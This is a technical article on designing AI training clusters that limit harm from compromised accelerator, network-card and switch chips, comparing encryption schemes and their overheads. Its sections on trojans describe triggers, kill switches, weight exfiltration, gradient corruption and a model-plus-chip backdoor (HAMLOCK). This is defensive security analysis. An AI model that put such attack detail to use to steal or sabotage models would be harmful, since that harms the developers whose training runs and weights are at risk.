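# Designing AI training clusters that limit the harm from untrusted accelerator and network chips

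## What a training cluster is made of and what a compromised chip could do in it

A training cluster is a large group of computers that work together to train one AI model. Accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processors (TPUs), do most of the arithmetic. A frontier cluster has tens of thousands of them. Network cards connect the servers to the network, and switches pass data from one cable to the next. A few companies design nearly all of these chips, and most of those companies outsource manufacturing to factories called foundries.

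Nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a chip's billions of transistors match its design. Somebody with access to the foundry could therefore slip a malicious change into every chip of one type, and the cluster's owner would be training a very valuable model on hardware that an adversary partly controls. A designer can limit the harm a compromised chip does, for instance by encrypting traffic, restricting what leaves the building, checking the chips' arithmetic or buying from several suppliers. Whether these measures help depends on which data pass through which chip.

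### One training step, chip by chip

Training runs in steps. In each step, the cluster feeds a batch of data through the model, measures the error in the predictions, and calculates how to change each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that make it up) to reduce the error. The list of proposed changes is called the gradient.

A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, allow 16 bytes of memory per weight during training, which covers the weight, its gradient and the running averages that the optimizer (the update rule) keeps. On that basis Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, needs at least 102 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs before it has processed a single word. So engineers split the model across a group of accelerators that together hold one full copy, which they call a replica. They run many replicas side by side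 on different data and average the gradients, so that all the copies stay identical. With $N$ replicas, where replica $i$ computes the gradient $g_i$, the average in *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant training, is

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} g_i$$

Every $g_i$ has to arrive. In ordinary synchronous training, losing one replica stops the whole job.

The worked numbers from here on use an example cluster of 98,304 accelerators, divided into 48 replicas of 2,048. The total comes from a test at Meta that used 12 replicas of 8,192 H100s, which Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. The smaller replica size is hypothetical but plausible, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 GPUs in total, according to Xu and colleagues.

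Accelerators sit in racks. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs, 36 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 18 switch chips. Each GPU is linked to every switch chip. These short, very fast links form the scale-up network, and Nvidia's version is called NVLink. The scale-out network connects the racks to each other and uses Ethernet or a rival standard, InfiniBand.

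GPUs can exchange data much faster within a rack than between racks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 6,144 GB300 GPUs in 21.9 days. Inside the rack, each GPU had 900 gigabytes per second of bandwidth in each direction (1.8 terabytes per second in total), compared with 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second in each direction between racks. A replica in the example cluster would fill a little over 28 such racks, so some of its internal traffic has to take the slower network.

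During one step the data move roughly as follows.

1. The accelerators collect the weights they need. In sharded training each accelerator stores only a slice of its replica's weights and fetches the rest from the others when the calculation reaches them. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, describe Meta's software doing this between servers, which means that network cards and switches carry the weights themselves. Other ways of splitting a model leave the weights where they are, and only intermediate results travel.
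2. The accelerators compute. They hold the weights in the clear (unencrypted) because they have to multiply with them. As they work they swap activations, the intermediate results. Xu and colleagues put one such exchange for Llama 3.1 at 268 megabytes, with a millisecond or two to finish it. Developers keep this traffic on the scale-up network where they can, so the scale-up switches handle activations in the clear, and weights too if the slices sit in the same rack.
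3. The replicas add up their gradients. In Meta's system, accelerators with the same position in different replicas form a ring. Each one receives part of the running total, adds its own numbers and sends the result to its neighbour. All the adding happens inside accelerators, and the network cards and switches only carry the numbers. Some networks do the adding in the switches instead. This is in-network reduction, and it requires the switch to read the gradients.
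4. Each accelerator updates its own slice of the weights. Nothing needs to cross the network for that. But every 100 steps Meta's system writes the weights and optimizer state to storage as a backup, and when a replica has to catch up after a failure, a healthy one copies its state into CPU memory for the other to fetch. CPUs and storage hold the weights at those moments.

If a model has a trillion two-byte weights, each accelerator in the example cluster is responsible for about 1 gigabyte of gradient in the third step. In a ring of 48, it sends $2 \times 47/48$ times that amount, or 1.9 gigabytes, on every training step.

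Gradients need the same protection as weights. Suppose an eavesdropper has one old copy of the weights and optimizer state, knows the update rule, and records the summed gradient at each later step. The eavesdropper can then redo the updates to reconstruct the current model.

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) describes the network that OpenAI and Microsoft use for their largest training runs. Every data packet contains a memory address and a key, and the receiving network card writes the packet straight to that address. A malicious card could therefore, in principle, alter data in memory as well as read what passes through it. The network typically spreads each connection over 128 to 256 paths, so a single compromised switch would carry only fragments of the traffic, but if every switch had the same trojan, together they would carry all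 of it.

The counts in the table are rough. They come from scaling up the GB300 rack and the two-tier switch layout of Araujo and colleagues to the size of the example cluster, with one network card per GPU as in the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

| Chip | Number in the example cluster | What it handles in the clear if nobody adds encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 98,304 | Weights, gradients, optimizer state, activations |
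| Scale-up switch chip | about 24,600 | Activations, plus any weights and gradients that move within a rack |
| Network card | 98,304 | Weights, gradients and activations that leave the rack |
| Scale-out switch | about 5,000 | The same traffic, in fragments |
| CPU | about 49,000 | Backups of the weights, and optimizer state that doesn't fit on the accelerator |

### Trojans, triggers and payloads

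A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits, which an attacker can make during design, fabrication or packaging. In a foundry-level compromise, the attacker inserts the trojan where the chips are made, so it may be present in every chip of a type. Trojans usually have a trigger, which is the condition that activates the trojan, and a payload, which is what the trojan then does. Until the trigger occurs, the chip works normally.

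The crudest payload is a kill switch, which stops the chip or slows it until it is useless. In a synchronous job, one missing replica halts the averaging for all the others, so disabling a few chips can stop the whole job. Some policy analysts have openly proposed a mechanism with the same effect. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a licence that an AI chip uses up as it computes, after which the chip throttles or turns off. The owner can plan for a declared mechanism like this, but a hidden kill switch would be a trojan. Nvidia has publicly denied that its chips contain one.

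Exfiltration means leaking the weights, or the cryptographic keys that protect them. A single network card at 400 gigabits per second could move the 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model within the cluster in 40 seconds. Getting the data out of the building is harder, which makes keys an attractive target, because a typical key is only 32 bytes long. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from the US Sandia National Laboratories, lists trojans in GPUs and TPUs as one possible route to extracting information. It also cites an attack that recovered entire models from unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its accelerator. That attack used physical access and needed no trojan, but a trojan in a chip on the same link would have access to the same data.

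A corruption payload makes a chip return wrong results. A crude version makes training crash, and people notice. A careful one would nudge the gradients so that the model turns out worse or picks up a behaviour the attacker wants, which is surely harder to do. Small changes can matter a lot. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent by flipping one bit in GPU memory. They attacked the memory of a working chip without using a trojan, but a trojan could have the same effect. Operators could also mistake sabotage for an accident, since healthy chips sometimes produce silent data corruption (wrong results with no error message).

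The simplest trigger is a counter that activates the trojan after a set number of hours or operations. It needs no message from the attacker and can activate the trojan in every chip at about the same time.

A rare value or sequence in the data a chip processes can also trigger a trojan. Cutting a cluster off from outside networks may not prevent this, because much training data comes from the public web, where an attacker may be able to plant a pattern that later reaches the accelerators. It is unclear how reliably the pattern would survive the data processing before it gets there.

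The remaining possibility is an outside signal, such as an unusual network packet. Cutting the cluster off from other networks makes such a signal much harder to deliver but doesn't affect a counter.

### What researchers have shown so far

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between a model and a chip. The attacker alters at most three neurons in an image classifier so that they respond unusually strongly to a chosen mark in the picture. The model still gives the right answer on a clean chip, but on a chip with the matching trojan, the response triggers a payload that changes the answer to a class the attacker chose.

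In that setting, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the simplest version of the backdoor misclassified every marked image across all four test datasets, and a version spread over several neurons misclassified about 95 percent. Without the bad chip, the altered model got fewer than 1 percent of marked images wrong, and two standard scanners for tampered models found nothing. In designs for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, the extra circuits took up at most about 0.1 percent of the chip's area. They added negligible power use in two of the three chip designs and a few percent in the other.

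The attack fits a training cluster badly because it needs somebody who knows the weights and can edit them, such as a contractor putting a finished model onto a custom chip for a phone or a car. A foundry makes accelerators before the model exists, and the weights change on every training step. Amgain and colleagues exclude GPUs from their scope. Swarup Bhunia, a co-author, told Help Net Security that the mechanism should generalize to language models, but the published tests cover only image classifiers. The trojan's small size probably does carry over to a training cluster, because the extra area was closest to zero on the larger chips and a data-centre accelerator is far larger than any of them.

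*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) studies sabotage that needs no trigger circuit and adds almost no area. It targets the multiply-accumulate unit, the circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is most of what a neural network computes. The circuit works correctly when delivered, but some of its transistors wear out faster than the chipmaker planned for, slowing it until it misses its timing deadlines and produces wrong results. In the simulations, accuracy hardly changed for the first years because the safety margin in the chip's timing absorbed the wear. After four years, the accuracy loss averaged 51 percent for image networks, 26 percent for a network that classifies molecules, and 14 percent for a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The largest loss was 64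 percent.

These figures come from circuit simulation at 22 nanometres, and nobody built the chip. The transformer was BERT, a small model by current standards, classifying sentences as positive or negative. The experiments tested models that were already trained, so the effect on training is a guess. Four years is also much longer than a 22-day pretraining run. In a cluster, the worry would be that errors rise in all chips of the same age at about the same time, after they have passed every acceptance test.

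*FINN-Tro* (2026) demonstrated a hardware trojan on a PYNQ-Z1, a small development board with a reconfigurable chip (an FPGA). A counter triggered the trojan, which reduced accuracy as intended while speed stayed near normal. It went unnoticed through the whole design process. The attacker inserted it through the software that generates the circuit and did not need a foundry.

The evidence consists of laboratory and simulated designs, many of them for small edge chips, and none of the three involves a data-centre accelerator. No foundry trojan in such an accelerator had been publicly confirmed by early December 2026. The hardware risks Osborne named at the end of November were memory exploits, firmware bypasses and counterfeit chips. Amgain and colleagues concede that incidents have not been widely observed in deep learning accelerators, but they point to documented silicon backdoors in military-grade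 FPGAs. The absence of cases is only mildly reassuring, because a dormant trojan produces nothing to report and a triggered one can be mistaken for a hardware fault.

### Why testing samples gives weak assurance

A careful buyer might pull some chips out of each delivery and examine them. Suppose the attacker has tampered with only ten of the example cluster's 98,304 accelerators, and the buyer picks 1,000 at random for a test that never misses a trojan. The chance that at least one of the ten is in the sample is

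$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1{,}000}{98{,}304}\right)^{10} \approx 0.10$$

The buyer misses all ten about 90% of the time. The closest thing to a perfect test is taking the chip apart layer by layer, which destroys it.

If the trojan is in every chip, testing one sample would be enough, provided the test could recognise it. But functional tests compare the chip's output with the right answer, so they reveal a trojan only if its trigger happens to occur during the test. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possibilities, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 585 years.

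Testers can also measure power draw or timing and look for a chip that differs from the rest. But chips of the same design always differ slightly, and additions as small as those in *HAMLOCK* can be indistinguishable from that variation. If the foundry is compromised, there may be no clean chip to compare against. The ageing attack produces wrong results only after the chip has aged, so measurements at delivery would not catch them.

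Inspecting a sample of chips is worthwhile because it makes an attack harder, though it can't support a claim that the chips are clean. Amgain and colleagues argue that hardware tests are impractical against their trojan, but they didn't run any. Bhunia's own suggested defence includes checking the finished silicon for malicious circuits, however small, and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

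### Why identical chips can fail together

Large clusters already tolerate frequent hardware failures. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, and their system keeps training on 11 replicas while it rebuilds the twelfth. In the example cluster, losing one of 48 replicas reduces throughput by about 2 percent. Training can continue because ordinary faults occur in different places at different times. If every accelerator contained the same shutdown timer, all 48 replicas would stop at once, leaving no healthy replica to copy from.

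Running the same calculation on two accelerators and comparing the results catches almost all accidental errors but misses a trojan that both chips share. If each accelerator has a one-in-a-million chance of an accidental error and the errors are independent, both go wrong once in a trillion calculations, and even then they seldom produce the same wrong number. But if both contain the same trojan, the same input activates it in each, they return the same wrong number, and the comparison passes. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause defeats several supposedly independent parts at once. A foundry-level compromise is a near-perfect example, so buying more chips of the same type adds capacity but not much protection.

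### Three degrees of distrust

Guarding against every chip at once is expensive, and an owner may have reasons to trust some chips more than others. Most of the defences make sense only once the owner has decided how much to trust each chip.

- Distrust of switches and cables only. The owner still relies on the accelerators and network cards, so encrypting the data before they reach a switch can prevent leaks. In-network reduction has to go, because the switch would need to read the gradients. A bad switch can still drop or delay traffic. Scale-up switches count here too, and their traffic never passes through a network card, so the accelerators would have to encrypt it themselves.
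- Distrust of network cards as well. Encryption now has to happen before the data reach the card, and the card must not hold the keys. Its ability to write straight to memory also becomes something to restrict.
- Distrust of accelerators as well. Encrypting the links can't hide the weights from the chip that computes with them in the clear. The owner has to fall back on limiting what leaves the cluster, checking results, tolerating some bad gradients and mixing chips from different sources.

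Whether an owner can reasonably distrust only some of the chips depends partly on who made them. Araujo and colleagues run their network on cards from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and on switch chips from Nvidia and Broadcom. An owner with Nvidia accelerators, AMD network cards and Broadcom switches can coherently distrust the switches alone, but one who buys all three from Nvidia has less reason to assume that a compromise would stop at the switches. Even separate brands are less independent than they look if the same foundry makes their chips.

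All three degrees assume the CPUs can be trusted. That is a large assumption, because CPUs start the jobs, control the network connections and sometimes hold a copy of the weights. A cluster that relies on this assumption has to protect its CPUs by other means.

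## Encrypting traffic so that switches and network cards cannot read it

Encryption protects data only from chips that carry it but cannot decrypt it. Any chip that decrypts the data can copy or change it, so the main question about an encryption scheme is which chips decrypt it.

### How authenticated encryption works

Most of the schemes below use AES-GCM, a form of authenticated encryption, which hides a message and lets the receiver detect tampering. The sender and receiver share a secret key, typically 256 bits long, and each packet goes through four steps.

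1. The sender picks a number that it has never used with this key before, usually by counting upwards. Cryptographers call this number a nonce.
2. The AES cipher turns the key and the nonce into a stream of random-looking bits.
3. The sender combines the stream with the data, bit by bit, to get the ciphertext. The receiver can generate the same stream and undo the step.
4. The sender computes a 16-byte tag from the key, the ciphertext and any headers that have to stay readable, and attaches it to the packet.

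The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the packet if the result differs from the tag it received. An attacker who changes even one bit without knowing the key has a negligible chance of producing a matching tag.

An attacker can still record a genuine packet and resend it later. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the usual remedy, in which both ends count the messages and build the nonce from the count, so the repeated packet fails the check.

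The scheme breaks if a sender uses a nonce twice with the same key. The two bit streams are then identical, so anyone who combines the two ciphertexts gets the difference between the two messages. The sender therefore has to switch to a new key before it runs out of nonces, which takes some planning because a training cluster sends data fast enough to use them up quickly.

### Encryption that ends at the next switch

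MACsec encrypts Ethernet traffic hop by hop, which means separately on each cable. The devices at the two ends of a cable share a key, and each switch decrypts what arrives and encrypts it again for the next cable. In a network with two tiers of switches, a packet travelling between distant racks typically passes through three switches and is unencrypted inside all of them.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI*, an article that promotes the chip designs of the security company Rambus, acknowledges that with MACsec every device on the path has to be trustworthy. MACsec is useful against somebody who taps a cable, which is a concern where fibres run between halls or through shared ducts, but it gives no protection against a trojan in the switches, however strong the cipher. A supplier who says that "all links are encrypted" may mean only that they use MACsec.

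### Encryption that ends at the network card

With end-to-end encryption between network cards, the switches carry only ciphertext. Three protocols do this, and they differ mostly in how they manage keys.

IPsec, the oldest option, protects traffic between two internet addresses. Each communicating pair agrees on its own keys, one for each direction. In the example cluster, a network card that might talk to the 2,047 others in its replica and its 47 counterparts in the other replicas would need about 4,200 keys. Fast cards can store that many, but the keys take up memory on the chip and someone has to set up every pair.

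Google's PSP, published in 2022, reduces the storage that network cards need for keys. The receiving card has a master key. Software on its server gets a key derived from the master key from the card and passes it to the sender. The sender puts a short label in each packet, and the receiving card uses the label to derive the key again, so it doesn't need to store a list of keys. A card that leaked its master key would expose everything other machines send to it.

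The third protocol is the transport security sublayer (TSS) of Ultra Ethernet, an open standard for AI networks from a consortium that includes AMD, Broadcom, Meta and Microsoft. TSS shares keys more widely, according to *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* by Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues (2025), who helped write the specification. A management program gives the same key to every card in a group called a secure domain, which can cover one training job or several. The program also replaces the key and decides which cards belong to the domain. Cards can use the shared key directly or derive separate sending keys from it.

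At this scale only the derived keys are practical. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that a key can safely encrypt between $2^{27}$ and $2^{34.5}$ packets, depending on the security assumptions. A card sending 4,096-byte packets at 400 gigabits per second sends about 12 million per second, so if it had its own sending key, that key would last between 11 seconds and 33 minutes. If all 98,304 cards in the example cluster encrypted at full speed with one shared key, they would reach even the highest limit in about 20 milliseconds. TSS can change the derived keys automatically as the packet count rises.

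Although each card has its own sending key, every card in the domain also holds the shared key and can derive all the sending keys from it. One card that leaks the shared key exposes the whole domain's traffic to anyone who can record it, and a set of compromised switches would be well placed to record it. Smaller domains limit the damage. The owner could have one domain for each replica and one for each ring of 48 accelerators that average their gradients, which would put each card in two domains. A leaked ring key would then expose 1/2,048 of the gradients. A leaked replica key would be much worse, because the weights that move inside one replica make up the complete model.

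All three protocols leave data unencrypted inside the network card and, unless something else protects it, on the link between the card and the accelerator, so they protect against untrusted switches but not untrusted network cards. TSS is optional in Ultra Ethernet, so a card can support the standard without it.

### Encrypting before the data reach the card

If the owner distrusts the network cards as well, the CPU or the accelerator has to encrypt the traffic. The most developed method is confidential computing, a set of hardware features that keep a program's memory encrypted and inaccessible to the rest of the machine. Intel and AMD build it into server CPUs, and Nvidia has offered it on its GPUs since the Hopper generation (H100). Its main purpose is to let customers run work on a cloud provider's machines without trusting the provider, but the same protections can keep a network card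 out of the program's memory.

In this mode the network card can't fetch data directly from the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the longer route, from the GPU to its server's CPU, then to the other server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU. The sending GPU encrypts the data and puts them in a shared area of CPU memory called a bounce buffer. The protected program on the CPU decrypts them, then has to encrypt them again with a key it shares with the other server before giving them to the network card.

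The card now handles only ciphertext and holds no keys. The CPU's memory protection also confines the card to the shared area, so a malicious card cannot write elsewhere in memory. However, this security depends on the CPUs, which hold both keys and briefly have access to the unencrypted data.

An emerging standard called TDISP would remove the detour. It lets a confidential program admit a device, such as a GPU or a network card, into its protected area over an encrypted link, so that the card can again exchange data directly with the GPU. This restores the speed but requires trusting the card. Owners who chose confidential computing to shut out the network cards would defeat that purpose by admitting them, so they should check which devices the software admits by default.

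Two other arrangements could, in principle, avoid the detour. Ordinary software on the accelerator could encrypt the data before passing them to the network card, though this would use some computing time. Or the owner could put a separate encryption device between each card and its switch, as some designs do on links between sites. That device would hide the data from the switches but not from the card, which would still handle them unencrypted, so only the first arrangement protects against both.

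### Encryption inside the rack

None of the protocols above covers scale-up traffic, which the accelerators have to encrypt themselves. Whether they can depends on the generation of chip.

Confidential computing across eight Nvidia Hopper GPUs encrypts the link to the CPU but not the NVLink traffic between GPUs, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, so the switches can read that traffic. Nvidia dropped NVLink encryption from that mode to improve performance, and the switches instead provide attestation, a signed statement of their identity and configuration. Attestation can show that a switch runs the right firmware, but not that its circuits haven't been compromised.

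Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption hardware for NVLink, but Nvidia describes it as covering up to eight GPUs in a server. An owner of GB300 racks, which each connect 72 Blackwell GPUs, should therefore assume that the scale-up switches can read everything they carry. Encryption for racks of that size came with Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in January 2026 and says is in full production. VentureBeat called it the first platform to provide confidential computing across a whole rack, with encryption on every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

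The first specification of UALink, an open alternative to NVLink backed by AMD and others, includes an optional encryption layer, so the owner has to ask whether each chip supports it.

It would also be sensible to ask Nvidia whether the NVLink switches hold any keys. Asad and Grunseid report that multicast, in which the switch copies one message to several GPUs, stops working in confidential mode. This would be expected if each pair of GPUs had its own key and the switch had none, but Nvidia may have blocked multicast for another reason.

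Even if those questions have good answers, this encryption protects an owner less when they buy GPUs and scale-up switches from the same company, because the GPUs hold the keys.

| Scheme | Where encryption ends | Chips that handle the data in the clear | Who holds the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Both ends of each cable | All switches, network cards, CPUs, accelerators | Each pair of neighbouring devices |
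| IPsec | Network cards | Network cards, CPUs, accelerators | Each pair of communicating cards |
| PSP | Network cards | Network cards, CPUs, accelerators | The receiving card, with derived keys at the senders |
| TSS | Network cards | Network cards, CPUs, accelerators | Every card in the domain and the key manager |
| Confidential computing through the CPU | CPUs and accelerators | CPUs, accelerators | CPUs and accelerators |
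| NVLink encryption | Accelerators | Accelerators, provided the switches have no keys | Accelerators |

The table assumes that CPUs sometimes handle copies of the data, as they do when the cluster saves a backup.

### What a switch can still learn and do

Switches need addresses to deliver packets, so the headers they use stay readable. Packet sizes and timing also stay visible. TSS lets the owner choose how much of the remaining header to encrypt, but encrypting more makes network faults harder to diagnose.

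Encrypted traffic still reveals a fair amount about a training run. An observer can see which accelerators exchange data, which shows how the owner has split up the model. The timing of the traffic shows how long each training step takes and when backups happen. The size of each exchange of activations depends on the model's width and on how much text the accelerators process at once, so an observer can use the byte counts to narrow down the model's shape. None of this reveals the weights, and most owners will accept it. Padding messages to a standard size and sending dummy traffic would hide more, but they use up bandwidth that training needs.

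When a switch carries only encrypted traffic, an attacker cannot trigger a backdoor in it by planting a pattern in web text, because the pattern never appears in the ciphertext. Counters, unusual addresses and unusual packet sizes can still serve as triggers.

A compromised switch can still drop or delay packets, and in synchronous training one slow connection can stall tens of thousands of accelerators. If the switch alters a packet, the packet fails its authentication check and the receiver requests it again, so tampering causes delay instead of corrupted data. This is a large improvement because delay is easier to notice than bad gradients.

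A hostile switch can delay traffic in ways that are hard to notice. Ultra Ethernet switches mark packets when their queues fill up, and the authentication tag doesn't cover these marks because switches have to be able to set them. One of the standard's congestion control methods cuts the sending rate sharply when marked packets also take a long time to arrive. A hostile switch could therefore make senders slow down by marking packets and holding them for a few extra microseconds, without dropping any. To the operators, this would look like ordinary congestion.

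Switches may also cut the contents off a packet during congestion and forward only the header, so that the receiver quickly knows what is missing. A hostile switch could do this at any time. Hoefler and colleagues take some precautions, such as requiring that a packet cut short in this way cannot open a new connection. Senders can move traffic to other paths if a few switches misbehave, but not if every switch has the same trojan. Nvidia likewise excludes denial of service from the threats its confidential computing defends against.

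### Adding up gradients that a switch cannot read

A switch ordinarily can't add numbers it can't read, so an owner who encrypts traffic end to end has to add them elsewhere, give the switches keys, or use a cipher that lets encrypted numbers be added.

**The accelerators can do the adding**, as they already do between replicas in Meta's system. Each accelerator in the ring decrypts what it receives, adds its own numbers, and encrypts the result for the next one. This creates more traffic than adding in the switch. *Flare* (2021), a design for in-network reduction, puts the saving from summing in the switch at about half the data that each machine sends. In the example cluster, each accelerator sends 1.9 gigabytes of gradients per step around the ring and would send about 1 gigabyte to a switch that did the adding. At 50 gigabytes per second, the difference adds less than 20 milliseconds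 to a step of several seconds, and adds nothing if the exchange overlaps with computation.

In-network reduction matters more for short, frequent sums, where latency is more important than bandwidth. *HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) cites earlier systems in which in-network reduction cut latency by a factor of 3 to 18. These sums occur inside a replica, mostly on the scale-up network.

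A switch that decrypts traffic to add it up needs keys and becomes one of the chips the owner has to trust, which defeats the purpose of encrypting the traffic. Chrapek and colleagues point out that with dynamic routing nobody knows in advance which switches will do the adding, so all of them would need the keys, and decrypting and re-encrypting adds delay at each one. Decrypting in the switch might still be reasonable for an owner who trusts one maker's switches and distrusts another's.

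With an additively homomorphic cipher, adding ciphertexts gives a valid ciphertext of the total, so data can be summed without decrypting it. Most such ciphers are far too slow for this job or make the data much larger. HEAR is a simple, fast one that uses random masks which cancel in the sum. It treats switches and network cards as untrusted but assumes that the machines doing the encrypting can be trusted.

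Suppose $N$ accelerators hold the numbers $x_0, \ldots, x_{N-1}$. For each one the group generates a random mask $r_i$ from secret keys. Each accelerator sends

$$c_i = x_i + r_i - r_{i+1}$$

except the last, which sends $c_{N-1} = x_{N-1} + r_{N-1}$. When the switch adds everything up, each mask from $r_1$ onwards occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so the result is the true total plus $r_0$. The accelerators know $r_0$ and subtract it.

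For example, suppose three accelerators hold the numbers 12, 30 and 7, which add up to 49. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 103 becomes 3 and −21 becomes 79. The masks are 58, 91 and 26.

| Accelerator | Its number | Calculation | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 + 58 − 91 = −21 | 79 |
| B | 30 | 30 + 91 − 26 = 95 | 95 |
| C | 7 | 7 + 26 = 33 | 33 |

The switch adds 79, 95 and 33 to get 207, which wraps around to 7. Each accelerator subtracts 58 and gets −51, which wraps around to 49, the correct total. The switch receives only numbers that look random without the masks. The group has to generate new masks for every sum, because reusing them would expose the difference between one step's gradients and the next.

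For whole numbers, this method works on existing switches, loses no precision and adds no bytes. An attacker who can choose some of the inputs still learns nothing about the others. But gradients are usually floating-point numbers, which consist of a fraction and an exponent (a power of two), and the method suits these badly. HEAR's floating-point version multiplies each number by a random number instead of adding a random number to it, and all the accelerators have to use the same multiplier for a given position in the gradient. The switch can therefore calculate the ratio between two accelerators' numbers, even though it can't read either of them. The switch also has to support non-standard arithmetic, with an exponent two bits longer than usual.

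An owner could get the stronger version by converting the gradients to whole numbers on a scale agreed beforehand. The sum of 48 numbers can be 48 times as large as the largest of them, so it needs six extra bits. With two-byte gradients, the owner would have to either limit each value to ten bits or switch to four-byte numbers, which would double the traffic and cancel the entire saving from in-network reduction.

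On Piz Daint, a Swiss supercomputer with 100-gigabit links, HEAR reached about 80 percent of the throughput of the standard communication library, using up to 32 machines and encrypting on CPUs. If that ratio carried over, halving the data would cut the transfer to $0.5/0.8$, or about 63 percent, of the time a ring takes. Four-byte numbers would cancel the halving, so the transfer would take $1/0.8$, or 125 percent, of the ring's time. In simulations of training, HEAR made each step between 3 and 31 percent longer. The worst case was ResNet-152, an image network whose machines exchanged only the sums that HEAR encrypts.

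HEAR also has no tamper check of its own. If the switch in the example adds 5 to its total, the accelerators get 54 instead of 49 and have no way to tell. Chrapek and colleagues describe an add-on in which each accelerator sends a tag along with its masked number,

$$\sigma_i = \frac{s_i - c_i}{Z} \bmod p$$

where $p$ is a large prime, $s_i$ is a secret number used once, and $Z$ is a secret that the accelerators share. The switch adds up the tags as well. The accelerators accept the total only if $\sum c_i + Z\sum \sigma_i$ equals $\sum s_i$, and a switch that doesn't know $Z$ can't adjust the tags to fit a false total. But with a 64-bit prime the tags can more than triple the amount of data, and no version was known for floating-point numbers.

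A recent paper, *DPAR* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), bases a secure sum on differential privacy, which hides individual contributions in random noise. For now, a designer who distrusts the switches should add up the gradients in the accelerators. This is the simplest of these options, keeps the ordinary tamper check, and adds little overhead for large gradients.

### What encryption inside a server costs

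The best public measurements come from Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai, a company with a commercial interest in showing that confidential computing adds little overhead. But their method was sound. They ran the same work on one server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs, with confidential computing on and then off, and changed nothing else.

They tested the NVLink connections on four of the GPUs.

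| Test | Off | On | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way write by the GPU's copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −11% |
| One-way write by the GPU's computing cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce (every GPU gets the sum) | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all (every GPU sends to every other) | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay for a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | about 4 times as long |

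The changes in the table are calculated from the paper's own bandwidth figures. The paper itself reports −10% for both all-reduce and all-to-all, but 185 and 156 do not differ by 10% whichever is used as the baseline. On these figures, all-reduce loses more than a plain copy by the copy engines, which leaves little need for the paper's explanation that the loss is smaller because pipelining hides some of the overhead. The very large numbers for writes are presumably totals over all pairs of GPUs, because no single GPU can send that fast, but this does not affect the percentages.

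A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* said that performance wouldn't degrade because the chip encrypts at or near line speed. A loss of 11 to 18 percent is small for encryption at this bandwidth, but not negligible. The slowdown on small writes matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which produce many short messages because they send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the model.

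The paper's main result for training on all eight GPUs is a slowdown of 10 to 13 percent. A conventional model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds per step instead of 13.95, which is 13 percent longer. A mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion weights took 11 percent longer. If the whole example cluster slowed by as much, the owner would lose the output of roughly 10,000 to 11,500 accelerators.

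A frontier run might well pay less. If lower bandwidth accounts for the whole slowdown, one can work out how much of the original step the GPUs spent waiting for communication:

$$\frac{15.8/13.95 - 1}{185/156 - 1} \approx 0.71$$

A run that spends 71 percent of its time on communication is badly balanced, and developers of large models work hard to overlap communication with computation. By the same calculation, a run that waited for communication 20 percent of the time would lose about 4 percent.

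Encryption could also slow training by more than 13 percent. In a third test, which the headline figure leaves out, the 41-billion-weight model did its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers (FP8) and took 24 percent longer with encryption. The paper attributes this to FP8 shortening the computing, so that communication takes up more of the step. That reasoning is right in general, and many developers now train in FP8. But without encryption the FP8 run took 14.5 seconds, longer than the 16-bit run's 13.95 seconds, which suggests a poorly tuned setup. Until somebody measures a well-tuned FP8 run, designers should treat 13 percent as a mid-range estimate rather than an upper limit.

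The company's more prominent claim, an overhead of 1 to 3 percent, is for inference (running a finished model) and is weak evidence about the overhead in training. Computation itself barely slowed in either case, and power use didn't rise.

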